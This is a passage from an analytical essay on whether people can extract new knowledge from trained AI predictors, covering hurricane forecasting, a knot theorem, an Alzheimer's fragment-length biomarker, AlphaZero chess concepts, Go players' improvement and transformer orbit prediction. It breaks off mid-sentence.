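As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, the winds that usually steer a hurricane were weak, and the models disagreed widely. According to NOAA, which includes the National Hurricane Center, forecasters predicted four days before landfall that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, and their track was off by only 11 nautical miles. Over the storm's life, DeepMind's model did about as well as the official forecast or slightly better, and considerably better than any other single model. These scores don't measure how much the model influenced the forecasters.

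Wallace Hogsett, the center's science operations officer, says in a National Weather Service interview that the center and its partners tested the AI tools thoroughly before using them for operational decisions. Forecasters then began to use the tools as guidance as they gained experience, without waiting for an explanation of how the tools worked.

Branwen's argument from speed is weak here. The center publishes each forecast three hours after the observations it starts from, so removing the forecasters would save at most three hours. The center issues hurricane warnings 36 hours before dangerous winds are expected, and emergency managers and residents then decide what to do. Weather forecasting therefore extends the case for non-agentic predictors from slow laboratory work to life-and-death decisions made within days. Like structural biologists, though, forecasters have decades of data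 and an agreed way to score predictions.

That scoring also lets them trust a model they can't explain, but it helps least with a storm stronger than any on record. For such a storm, knowing whether the model had learned physics or only familiar patterns would be valuable, but nobody can yet read that from its internals.

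## A knot theorem and an Alzheimer's blood test: findings drawn from trained predictors

Researchers who looked inside protein and weather models mostly recovered what biologists and meteorologists already knew. In two other fields, studying a trained predictor led researchers to a new idea. One is now a theorem about knots, and the other is a possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Neither predictor took actions, so both cases test the extraction claim without the complication of a model that learned by acting.

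### From a network to a theorem

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting it. To tell knots apart, mathematicians compute invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however the loop moves. Some are geometric, such as lengths and volumes measured in the space around the knot, which for most knots has a natural curved geometry called hyperbolic. Others are algebraic and come from a quite different branch of the subject. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), a team of DeepMind researchers and mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney, suspected that the two kinds were connected in a way nobody had noticed.

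The algebraic invariant they chose was the signature σ, a whole number. One way to compute it starts with a surface that has the knot as its edge, like a soap film on a bent wire. Loops on this surface wind around one another, and a symmetric table of numbers records how often. Any such table has a set of numbers called eigenvalues, which can be calculated from it, and the signature is the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. Topologists care about the signature because it limits how simple a surface with the knot as its edge can be in four dimensions.

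The team used existing software to calculate invariants for about 2.7 million knots. They trained an ordinary network, with three layers of 300 units, to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On knots outside its training set, the network gave the exact signature 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2.

To find out which measurements mattered, they used attribution. For each measurement *x*ᵢ, they averaged how sharply the network's error *L* responded to small changes in it, over all the knots in a dataset *X*:

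*r*ᵢ = (1/|*X*|) Σ |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ|

Three numbers stood out, and a second network given only those three did about as well as the first. They all describe the surface of a tube that surrounds the knot. Cutting this surface open and flattening it gives a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, goes once around the tube. With λ placed along the horizontal axis, its length is enough to describe it, but μ is slanted and needs two numbers, a horizontal and a vertical part, which mathematicians write as one complex number.

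The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(*K*) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

Here *K* is the knot and Re means the horizontal part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. Someone who sets off along the tube at right angles to a loop around it will return to that loop after travelling once along the knot. The slope is the number of times they have also gone around the tube by then, which need not be a whole number.

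The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. For one knot with 12 crossings, λ is 27.7 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51*i*, so the slope is −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the signature is −8. A straight-line fit to the slope alone predicted signatures with 78% accuracy, the same as the original network.

The first conjecture was that the volume of the space around the knot, vol(*K*), limits the gap between the two quantities:

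|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂

This is false, although several large datasets supported it. The mathematicians suspected that a special kind of knot might break it, built about 36,000 such knots from braids, and found counterexamples. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) explain why it fails in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. When three strands of a knot run in the same direction and are twisted together, each full twist changes the slope by about 9 and twice the signature by about 8, so the gap between them grows by about 1 per twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists one adds.

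The theorem they eventually proved has an extra term. There is a constant *c* such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) inj(*K*)⁻³

The injectivity radius, inj(*K*), is small when the space around the knot contains very short closed paths, as it does after heavy twisting. It is rarely very small in practice, and the team thinks *c* may be no more than 0.3. In their proof, they construct a surface whose edge follows the slope as closely as possible, and show that volume and injectivity radius limit how complicated this surface has to be. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland then gives the signature from the surface.

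The theorem is useful within topology, for example in studying the three-dimensional spaces made by removing a tube around a knot and gluing it back differently. If the knot is hyperbolic, nearly all of these spaces are hyperbolic too, and the theorem narrows down where to look for the exceptions.

### What the mathematicians supplied

According to DeepMind (2021), attribution techniques guided Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians, to discover the natural slope. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, credits the network with less in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021). He divides the project into 11 steps and finds machine learning in only two of them. The network showed that geometry predicts the signature, and attribution reduced the inputs to three. People chose the candidate invariants, invented the slope, plotted it against the signature, made the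 conjecture, looked for counterexamples, and revised and proved the claim. They even had to work out the form of the relationship, since the network showed only that λ and μ were enough to predict σ.

Davis also objects to describing this as guiding intuition. To grasp a concept intuitively is to make sense of it in terms of familiar things like space or motion. A list of important variables doesn't provide that understanding, although it can help a mathematician decide where to look.

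By the grades used for the orchard, the theorem is a new finding, and proof is a stricter test than any experiment. The slope is also close to a full explanation, because a linear function of it predicts as accurately as the network did. But the mathematicians wrote that explanation themselves rather than finding it in the network's weights.

The method also made very little use of the network's internals. Anyone could estimate the same sensitivities by changing each measurement slightly and running the network again. In that respect the project is closer to Hakim and Masanam's experiments on Pangu-Weather than to reading features out of activations. So it is good evidence that a predictor can lead people to new knowledge, but weaker evidence that they can find such knowledge by examining the network's internals.

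### Whether a simpler method would have found the slope

Davis argues that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. Deep learning does best when there are many low-level inputs and their relationship to the output is very complex, as with images or text. This problem had about a dozen inputs, only three of which mattered, and a simple approximate formula connected them to the output.

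Later work supports him. *KAN* (2024) introduces a type of network that learns a curve for each connection, which people can then inspect. On the same problem, a version with about 200 parameters reached 81.6% accuracy, while DeepMind's network had hundreds of thousands of parameters. A laboratory at Georgia Tech then found, in unpublished work, that an ordinary network with 60 parameters, not much more elaborate than a regression, could reach 80%.

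The KAN researchers also had software convert their networks into formulas. When they told it to look for one polynomial divided by another, it returned this, with μ_r and μ_i for the two parts of μ:

4.76 λμ_r / (3.09 μ_i + 6.05 μ_r² + 3.54 μ_i²)

This is similar to the human formula, λμ_r / (μ_r² + μ_i²), and its accuracy on their test was 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for the human one. But the researchers already knew the answer, and without the hint about division the software produced formulas that were much harder to interpret. Only the human formula has a clear geometric meaning, which the proof depended on.

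Even a network may have been unnecessary, because the pattern was visible in a scatter plot that anyone with the data could have made. In the proof paper, Davies and colleagues describe initial scatter plots of several pairs of invariants, where the strongest and most surprising correlation was between the signature and the real part of μ. They also credit machine learning with this observation, so it isn't clear whether the plots or the machine learning came first.

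Mathematicians had studied the field intensively, but nobody had found this connection. The network made it easy to check many measurements at once for a connection that no theory suggested.

The second result in the Nature paper is harder to attribute to simple statistics. It concerns a 40-year-old conjecture in representation theory, the mathematics of symmetry. The conjecture says that one can calculate a certain polynomial from a diagram of points and arrows. The diagrams have up to 362,880 points, so it is hard for people to develop any intuition for them. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomials and used attribution to find the parts of each diagram that mattered most. One kind of arrow appeared in those parts more often than expected, even though the network was never given labels distinguishing the kinds of arrow.

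This observation led the mathematicians to a new way of splitting each diagram in two, and they proved that every diagram has at least one such split that gives the right polynomial. The conjecture would be true if all such splits did. They checked by computer that all of them do for about 3 million diagrams, but did not prove it in general. Davis accepts that his point about ordinary statistics does not apply here, and that the mathematicians learned something from the analysis that they had not anticipated.

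### Reading an Alzheimer's classifier

Dying cells release DNA into the blood in short fragments. Inside a cell, DNA wraps around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between the spools, so the length of a fragment gives some information about how the cell had packed its DNA. About 147 letters of DNA wrap around one spool, or 167 with the stretch that links it to the next. Cells also attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, which helps control which genes are active. Researchers looking for signs of disease in this kind of DNA usually examine its methylation.

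Prima Mente, a company that works on brain diseases, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on human DNA with its methylation recorded. The training data contained 1.9 trillion tokens, each a letter of DNA or a methyl group. Pleiades learned first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on top of it to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The classifier combines Pleiades' activations for many DNA fragments into a summary of each region of the genome, then combines these summaries into a prediction for the patient.

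Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, worked with Prima Mente to determine what this classifier relied on. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes how they did it.

The researchers began with probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less well. Probes can't show which information the classifier uses, so the researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied attribution to its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classification. All nine correlated strongly with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to dominate.

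Length is probably easy for such a model to represent, because it is the number of letters in the input. A classifier trained on only 81 patients may rely on whatever is easiest to use. The attribution therefore shows what this classifier relied on, but another signal in the blood might be more informative.

The researchers also plotted Pleiades' activations in three dimensions and found that fragments of increasing length trace a U-shaped curve. They took changes in its curvature as a sign that the model represents some lengths more precisely than others, notably those connected with nucleosomes. This evidence is hard to weigh because the post describes 167 letters as a point of minimum curvature in one place and as a peak in another.

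The researchers next tested whether fragment length could be used to detect Alzheimer's without Pleiades. For each of 354 regions, they calculated seven statistics, such as the median fragment length or the share of fragments too short to wrap a whole spool. This gave 2,478 candidate features. To reduce differences between laboratory batches, they replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions. They then drew 100 random resamples of the training patients and kept the features that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them.

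Eleven features survived. A logistic regression turns them into a probability:

P(Alzheimer's) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₁*x*₁₁))

Each *x* is one of the 11 features, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Many of the 11 features involve short fragments. A laboratory could calculate all of this from sequenced blood on an ordinary computer, without running Pleiades.

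### How much 25 people can show

The researchers tested the regression on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, and it had an AUROC of 0.78. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient than to a randomly chosen person without the disease. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUROC of 1.

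Goodfire also put methylation features through the same selection procedure, along with estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Features | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Final classifier, on a Parkinson's dataset | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

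Suppose 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's and 13 did not. That makes 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 means the test ranked about 122 pairs correctly. Each patient appears in 13 pairs, so moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.08. A few unusual people can therefore change the result a great deal.

This is why the interval is so wide. The data are reasonably compatible with both an excellent test, at 0.95, and a nearly useless one, at 0.56. They do suggest that the regression is better than chance. Its advantage over methylation is less certain, because the methylation interval reaches 0.79 and so overlaps the fragment-length interval, which starts at 0.56. The same 25 people took both tests, so a direct comparison could be more precise than the two intervals suggest, but Goodfire doesn't give an interval for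 the difference.

Such an interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of people, so going from about 0.2 on either side to 0.05 would take about 16 times as many people, or about 400.

Interpretability can show which features drive a prediction, but Goodfire acknowledges that those features may reflect how the data was collected rather than the disease. Studying more people would not fix this. For example, if a clinic left patients' samples standing longer than those of healthy volunteers before processing them, the patients' DNA might have broken down further. Fragment length would then separate the two groups even if it were unrelated to Alzheimer's. The second cohort makes this kind of explanation less likely, unless both cohorts had the same flaw.

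Age is another possible confounder. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a study of 1,446 people, found that the sizes of DNA fragments in the blood change with age. The Oxford patients and controls were well matched for age and sex, which reduces the risk that the regression learned to detect age. An age difference between the OPTIMA patients and controls could still have raised or lowered the test score.

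The Parkinson's result could mean that the classifier detects something specific to Alzheimer's, which would be useful to doctors. But the classifier would also fail on the Parkinson's dataset if it had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples that the Parkinson's samples lacked.

The knot project went through a similar stage, when its first conjecture fitted millions of knots but was wrong. The mathematicians also suspected, from their plots, that the signature and the real part of μ always have the same sign when the signature is large relative to the volume. They later constructed knots for which this fails, so the slope predicts the wrong sign for them. Proving a theorem let them state exactly what was true of every hyperbolic knot, including kinds missing from the data. Researchers can't prove a claim about Alzheimer's that way, so they have to test it on many more people, using identically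 handled samples, and then do experiments to find out whether the disease changes how cells cut their DNA.

### Who has checked the blood test

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* presents Prima Mente as a customer, lists the product it used, and invites other companies to get in touch. It says that Prima Mente needed to narrow down its model's possible signals to move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. The research post has 15 authors, all from the two firms. The finding may still be right, and the post discloses its small samples, but the commercial interest makes an outside check more useful than usual.

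No peer-reviewed paper on the blood test seems to have appeared by October 2026. Goodfire says that the test is being validated in larger cohorts and that a publication will follow. A 2025 preprint on the underlying model, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, claimed high accuracy in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. The machine learning conference ICML has since listed a paper on the model, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*. Its abstract covers other tasks and mentions neither Alzheimer's nor fragment length, so its acceptance does not amount to peer review of the blood test.

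Fragment length is thus a promising hypothesis but not yet a new finding in the sense used for the orchard. It has passed one small test outside the model, and no hypothesis from the protein models has done so.

### Measuring fragments without Pleiades

Researchers were already measuring fragment length in other diseases. Cui, Du and colleagues (2020), in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, compared 48 people who had recently had a stroke with 20 healthy people. Heuer (2024), in a poster from the University of California, Los Angeles, reported shorter fragments in people with ALS, another neurodegenerative disease, than in healthy controls in two independent cohorts. Neither comparison required a model of the genome. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* discusses fragment patterns as possible biomarkers in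 diseases of ageing, including neurodegenerative ones.

Goodfire claims to be the first to apply these methods systematically to Alzheimer's. That may be correct, but it was a fairly small step from applying them to ALS. A geneticist who took that step could have calculated the same 2,478 statistics and fitted the same regression. In its own table, Goodfire uses one procedure to compare fragment length, methylation and cell types on new patients. Someone who had run only that comparison would have picked fragment length without looking inside a neural network. Pleiades did influence which length ranges the researchers chose, but those ranges also match what biologists already knew about nucleosomes.

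Goodfire calls its contribution "hypothesis triage", a way to decide which of many possible signals to test first. The evidence supports this modest claim reasonably well. The researchers expected methylation to matter, but analyzing the model pointed them to length, which did better on the new patients. Showing that the model was necessary would require finding a signal that the obvious statistics miss, and the representation theory result comes closer to that.

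### The cost in expert labour

In 2020 Hubinger left open how much effort it would take to extract knowledge from a model, and whether a team could do it without losing its lead. These two cases give only a partial answer, because neither project has published the hours people spent on it.

Finding the knot theorem required little computing. Davies and colleagues say that the models train within several hours on a computer with a single graphics processor, and they did not need to tune the knot network's settings. Averaging the gradients is a small calculation by comparison. Professional topologists did the most demanding work. They had to know which invariants were worth including, recognise that three numbers described the shape of a parallelogram, and prove the result. Better interpretability tools would have saved them little time.

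The medical case needed more work on the model. Goodfire's research scientists joined Prima Mente's team, trained the autoencoder, traced its features back to signals in the blood and tested how well they generalised. Laboratory and clinical validation comes afterwards and is likely to cost much more. But Prima Mente could afford to test only some of the thousands of possible biomarkers, so extraction may pay for itself if it prevents a long series of failed experiments.

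Prima Mente is already using Pleiades while research on its internals continues. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports that the model is part of a live clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, where it is meant to help classify patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Prima Mente claims an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when the model is combined with protein biomarkers. Here Pleiades is an ordinary tool, and using it now avoids the delay that Hubinger's question implies.

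His question also concerned a team that would depend on extraction for much of its knowledge. The knot network and the Alzheimer's classifier each pointed people to a small set of variables that specialists in the field were ready to study for a long time. A microscope team would need many such results in a row, and neither project shows whether a second result would take less work than the first.

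## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned by choosing moves, unlike the knot network and the Alzheimer's classifier, which only made predictions. It therefore belongs in the earlier grid's cell for agents whose internals people study, and it can support only the extraction claim.

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to decide which lines of play to explore, and AlphaZero plays the move that looks best after the search. It improved by playing against itself. The network learned to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, which made later searches stronger.

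Chess players already learn from programs like AlphaZero by checking which moves the programs rate highest, but they check only the positions and moves that occur to them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from AlphaZero's activations instead, hoping to find ideas that no human had thought to look for.

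### Finding a concept without naming it

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the activations at one layer, given by a list of numbers, *v*, with one entry for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its entry in *v* and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept.

A probe would need positions that somebody had already labelled. To do without labels, the researchers compared better and worse lines of play. In one puzzle, most players would continue a promising attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. The search has explored both lines, so researchers can record the network's activations along each. They then look for the simplest direction on which the better line always scores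 at least as high:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ denotes the activations *t* moves into the better line, *z*ₜ⁻ those at the same point in the worse line, and *T* the length of the line. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁ pushes most entries of *v* to zero. An all-zero *v* would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version has to rule that out, for example by requiring a minimum gap. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added worse lines that branch off a few moves later, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident.

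The researchers chose positions from AlphaZero's own games where two late versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. The difference between them probably came from something AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the resulting directions were useless, because they fitted only one position or described something familiar. Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

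The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of those positions to match the final version's move probabilities and was tested on the rest. A second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student trained on the concept's positions improved more, and after 50 passes through a small set it reached a level that would have required 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. It also did better than the second student on random positions, so part of what it learned was probably general. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

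The second filter concerned novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network, did the same with positions from AlphaZero's games, and extracted the *k* main directions from each set of activations. If *u*ᵢʰ are the directions from human games and *u*ᵢᵃ those from AlphaZero's, then

novelty(*v*) = min ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*u*ᵢʰ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*u*ᵢᵃ‖²

Each term is the error left after rebuilding *v* as closely as possible from one set, with βᵢ and γᵢ as the weights. A concept passed if the error was smaller with AlphaZero's set for every *k* tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one, so out of 1,000 candidates about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

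The novelty score is a reasonable screen, but it measures which positions occur in human games, as AlphaZero represents them, rather than what grandmasters know. A player may understand an idea but rarely get to use it because good opponents avoid the positions where it works.

### Four players and 13 concepts

To turn a concept into puzzles, the researchers found positions where the same direction separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. AlphaZero's move was the solution. They gave the puzzles to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts, in three phases:

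1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. The player solved four new puzzles for each concept.

The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
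| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In the journal version, the fourth player's final score is 7 of 15. This looks like a misprint for 7 of 16, which fits both the stated gain of 6 percentage points and the percentages in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

All four players improved, and their overall score rose from 25% to 46%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 times its standard error,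 instead of about seven times. That still suggests a real improvement, but much less decisively.

A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the student network was compared with a twin trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. They think experienced players are less prone to this because such players look for these moves anyway. That may be so, but a player who has just seen 12 solutions in which the obvious move is wrong has reason to distrust the obvious move in the thirteenth puzzle, whatever concept it belongs to. Puzzle difficulty also varied, and with four puzzles per concept, a couple of easy ones could produce a gain.

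A better experiment could have half the players study AlphaZero's solutions to equally surprising positions that have no concept in common, then give everyone the same final test. The obstacle is finding enough players, because very few people play at this level and each puzzle takes them a long time. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say a larger study is needed.

### What the grandmasters could put into words

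In the first puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 after a black pawn advances to h6 to attack it. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White then stands better, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

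In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster also missed this, but explained it clearly after seeing AlphaZero's line: the queen keeps a black knight off a good square, protects a pawn, and will be better placed if White later advances the pawn beside the king, an advance the grandmaster called "not natural". The same player's score for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four on new puzzles.

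The grandmasters could give reasons for a particular move once they knew it. They described the ideas as "clever" and "something new", and one remarked that an idea was "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. But none of them seems to have stated the concept itself in a way that would tell another player when to use it. Schut and colleagues tried to, describing it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit many good chess moves, and they concede that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. They also mapped how the concept relates to ones that people have already labelled, and found links to gaining space and recapturing material, which help to place it among known concepts but don't define it.

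### A finding or a trained skill

The concepts don't qualify as new findings by the grades used for the orchard, because nobody has stated a claim that could be tested. If the improvement is real, the players acquired a skill: they learned to recognise a kind of position and find the right plan. Coaches have long taught chess this way, with sets of puzzles on a theme. A skill can guide decisions, but a grandmaster can't publish it or combine it with someone else's. The experiment checked the skill only by comparing the players' moves with AlphaZero's.

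Narrower claims would qualify, such as that the bishop belongs on g5 in that one position. Another strong chess program could test that claim. But it comes from AlphaZero's search, and anyone with access to AlphaZero could have got it by entering the position.

The grandmasters studied only outputs, in the form of positions and AlphaZero's continuations, and never saw its activations. The internals determined only which positions went into the same lesson. That could be very valuable, because good teaching depends heavily on choosing examples, and the filtering gives some evidence that the choice mattered for a student network. But the experiment didn't compare how people learn from lessons built from AlphaZero's internals with how they learn from lessons built any other way.

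### Go players who never opened the network

Professional Go players provide a much larger sample of people learning from a superhuman program, and they did it without any concept extraction. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong programs became available to players over the following year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to score each one:

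quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

For example, if KataGo's choice gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's choice gives 51%, the move scores 97%.

Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. It rose by about 1.1 points for the first move in each game that departed from every earlier recorded game, and by about 0.6 points for all other moves. Before the programs arrived, those departures had been 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards they were only 0.1 points worse, and players made them earlier in the game. Gains of this size are small for one move, but each player makes about 30 moves in the part of the game the researchers analysed.

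Players might simply have memorised what the programs do. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had also improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have left all recorded sequences, so memorised answers should be of little use, yet quality rose there too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred move, and found the same improvement.
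- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the pre-2016 records, so that copied moves would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

This is good evidence that players learned something general. It can't show that novelty caused the improvement, as Shin and colleagues say, and a before-and-after comparison also has no control group. An earlier paper comes closer to having one. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) compared players with and without access to AI programs and found that only those with access improved significantly. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a general improvement in training would probably have helped both.

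*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) draws evidence from the timing of two programs' releases. Players could see only AlphaGo's moves. The open-source program Leela Zero, released later, also let them follow the analysis behind each move, and it was after this that their decisions became more like the program's. The essayist Karlsson doubts that seeing the reasoning explains the improvement. A freely available program also lets players check far more positions than they could find in AlphaGo's published games, so they may have improved through practice alone.

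Whichever explanation is right, Go players learned from lines of play and evaluations produced by the program's search, much as the chess grandmasters did. Go players chose their own positions and had years to study them, while the grandmasters were given positions grouped using AlphaZero's activations and had a fixed amount of time. Go is therefore the baseline for judging concept extraction, and there is no evidence yet that concept extraction teaches players more. The Go results also show that people can absorb a good deal of superhuman knowledge without anyone being able to read the network that contains it.

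### Testing Olah's curve

Olah conjectured in 2019 that networks get easier to interpret as they improve to about human level, and harder beyond it, where their concepts are well defined but unfamiliar to people. Chess and Go programs are among the few systems clearly above human level.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations. These emerged during training, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. If good play requires certain concepts, people and programs may arrive at them separately. A superhuman network can evidently keep the familiar concepts and add strange ones, so a single curve for the whole network is too simple.

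The concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted fit the later part of the curve quite well. They were crisp enough for a single direction to pick out examples that another network could learn from, and alien enough that neither the researchers nor world champions could say what the examples had in common. But the researchers had selected concepts that AlphaZero learned late and that were absent from human games, so the strangeness of these concepts doesn't show how common such concepts are in AlphaZero. The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, but that figure doesn't show this either, because it depended on a student network and a threshold rather than on whether people could understand the concepts.

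*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of drift away from human concepts. In a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level, early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. This resembles the decline in Olah's curve, though his curve compares networks of different strength rather than layers of one network. Late layers have to produce a move, and information about the centre may fade there simply because the network has finished using it.

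Hubinger, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, suggested that the decline in interpretability might appear only because people do the reading, and that interpretability might instead level off for a reader with AI assistance. The student network slightly supports this, because it quickly learned concepts that grandmasters found difficult. But it was an earlier version of the same program, and learning a concept did not enable it to explain anything to a person.

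A proper test of the curve would extract concepts in the same way from versions of one program, ranging from beginner to superhuman strength, and measure how long people of similar ability need to understand them. The versions of AlphaZero saved during training would be suitable. That measurement would require many more than four players and a way to tell when someone has understood a concept that nobody can describe.

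## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

Researchers who looked inside protein, weather and chess networks mostly found concepts that people already had or could not put into words. Their tools may be too weak to find more, or the networks may predict well without containing the explanations people hope to extract. It is hard to tell which with proteins or weather, because nobody has a complete list of what there is to find. Planetary orbits are a cleaner test because people already know the law that explains them, the law of gravity, and it is short.

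In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict a planet's position very accurately, but they could not say why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law for the force between two bodies of masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The same law applies to moons and falling objects, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

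### Testing a network by giving it new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet had not moved.

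To find out what these predictions were based on, the researchers devised a test called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when the data leave several options open. The researchers fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on a small new task and then examine its answers, whereas the probes in the orchard example examined activations.

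Their simplest example is a row of five positions. A counter starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. A network trains on long lists of such moves, without ever receiving the positions. The test then works like this:

1. Give each position a random label, for example 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the position where the counter ends up.
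3. Have the network label lists that it was not fine-tuned on.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, 100 times in all.

"Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. A network that generalises by position will give them the same label every time, whatever the labels are. "Right, right, right" ends at position 4, so its label should differ from theirs about half the time. If *ŷ*ᵢ and *ŷ*ⱼ are the network's labels for two lists, the two scores are based on

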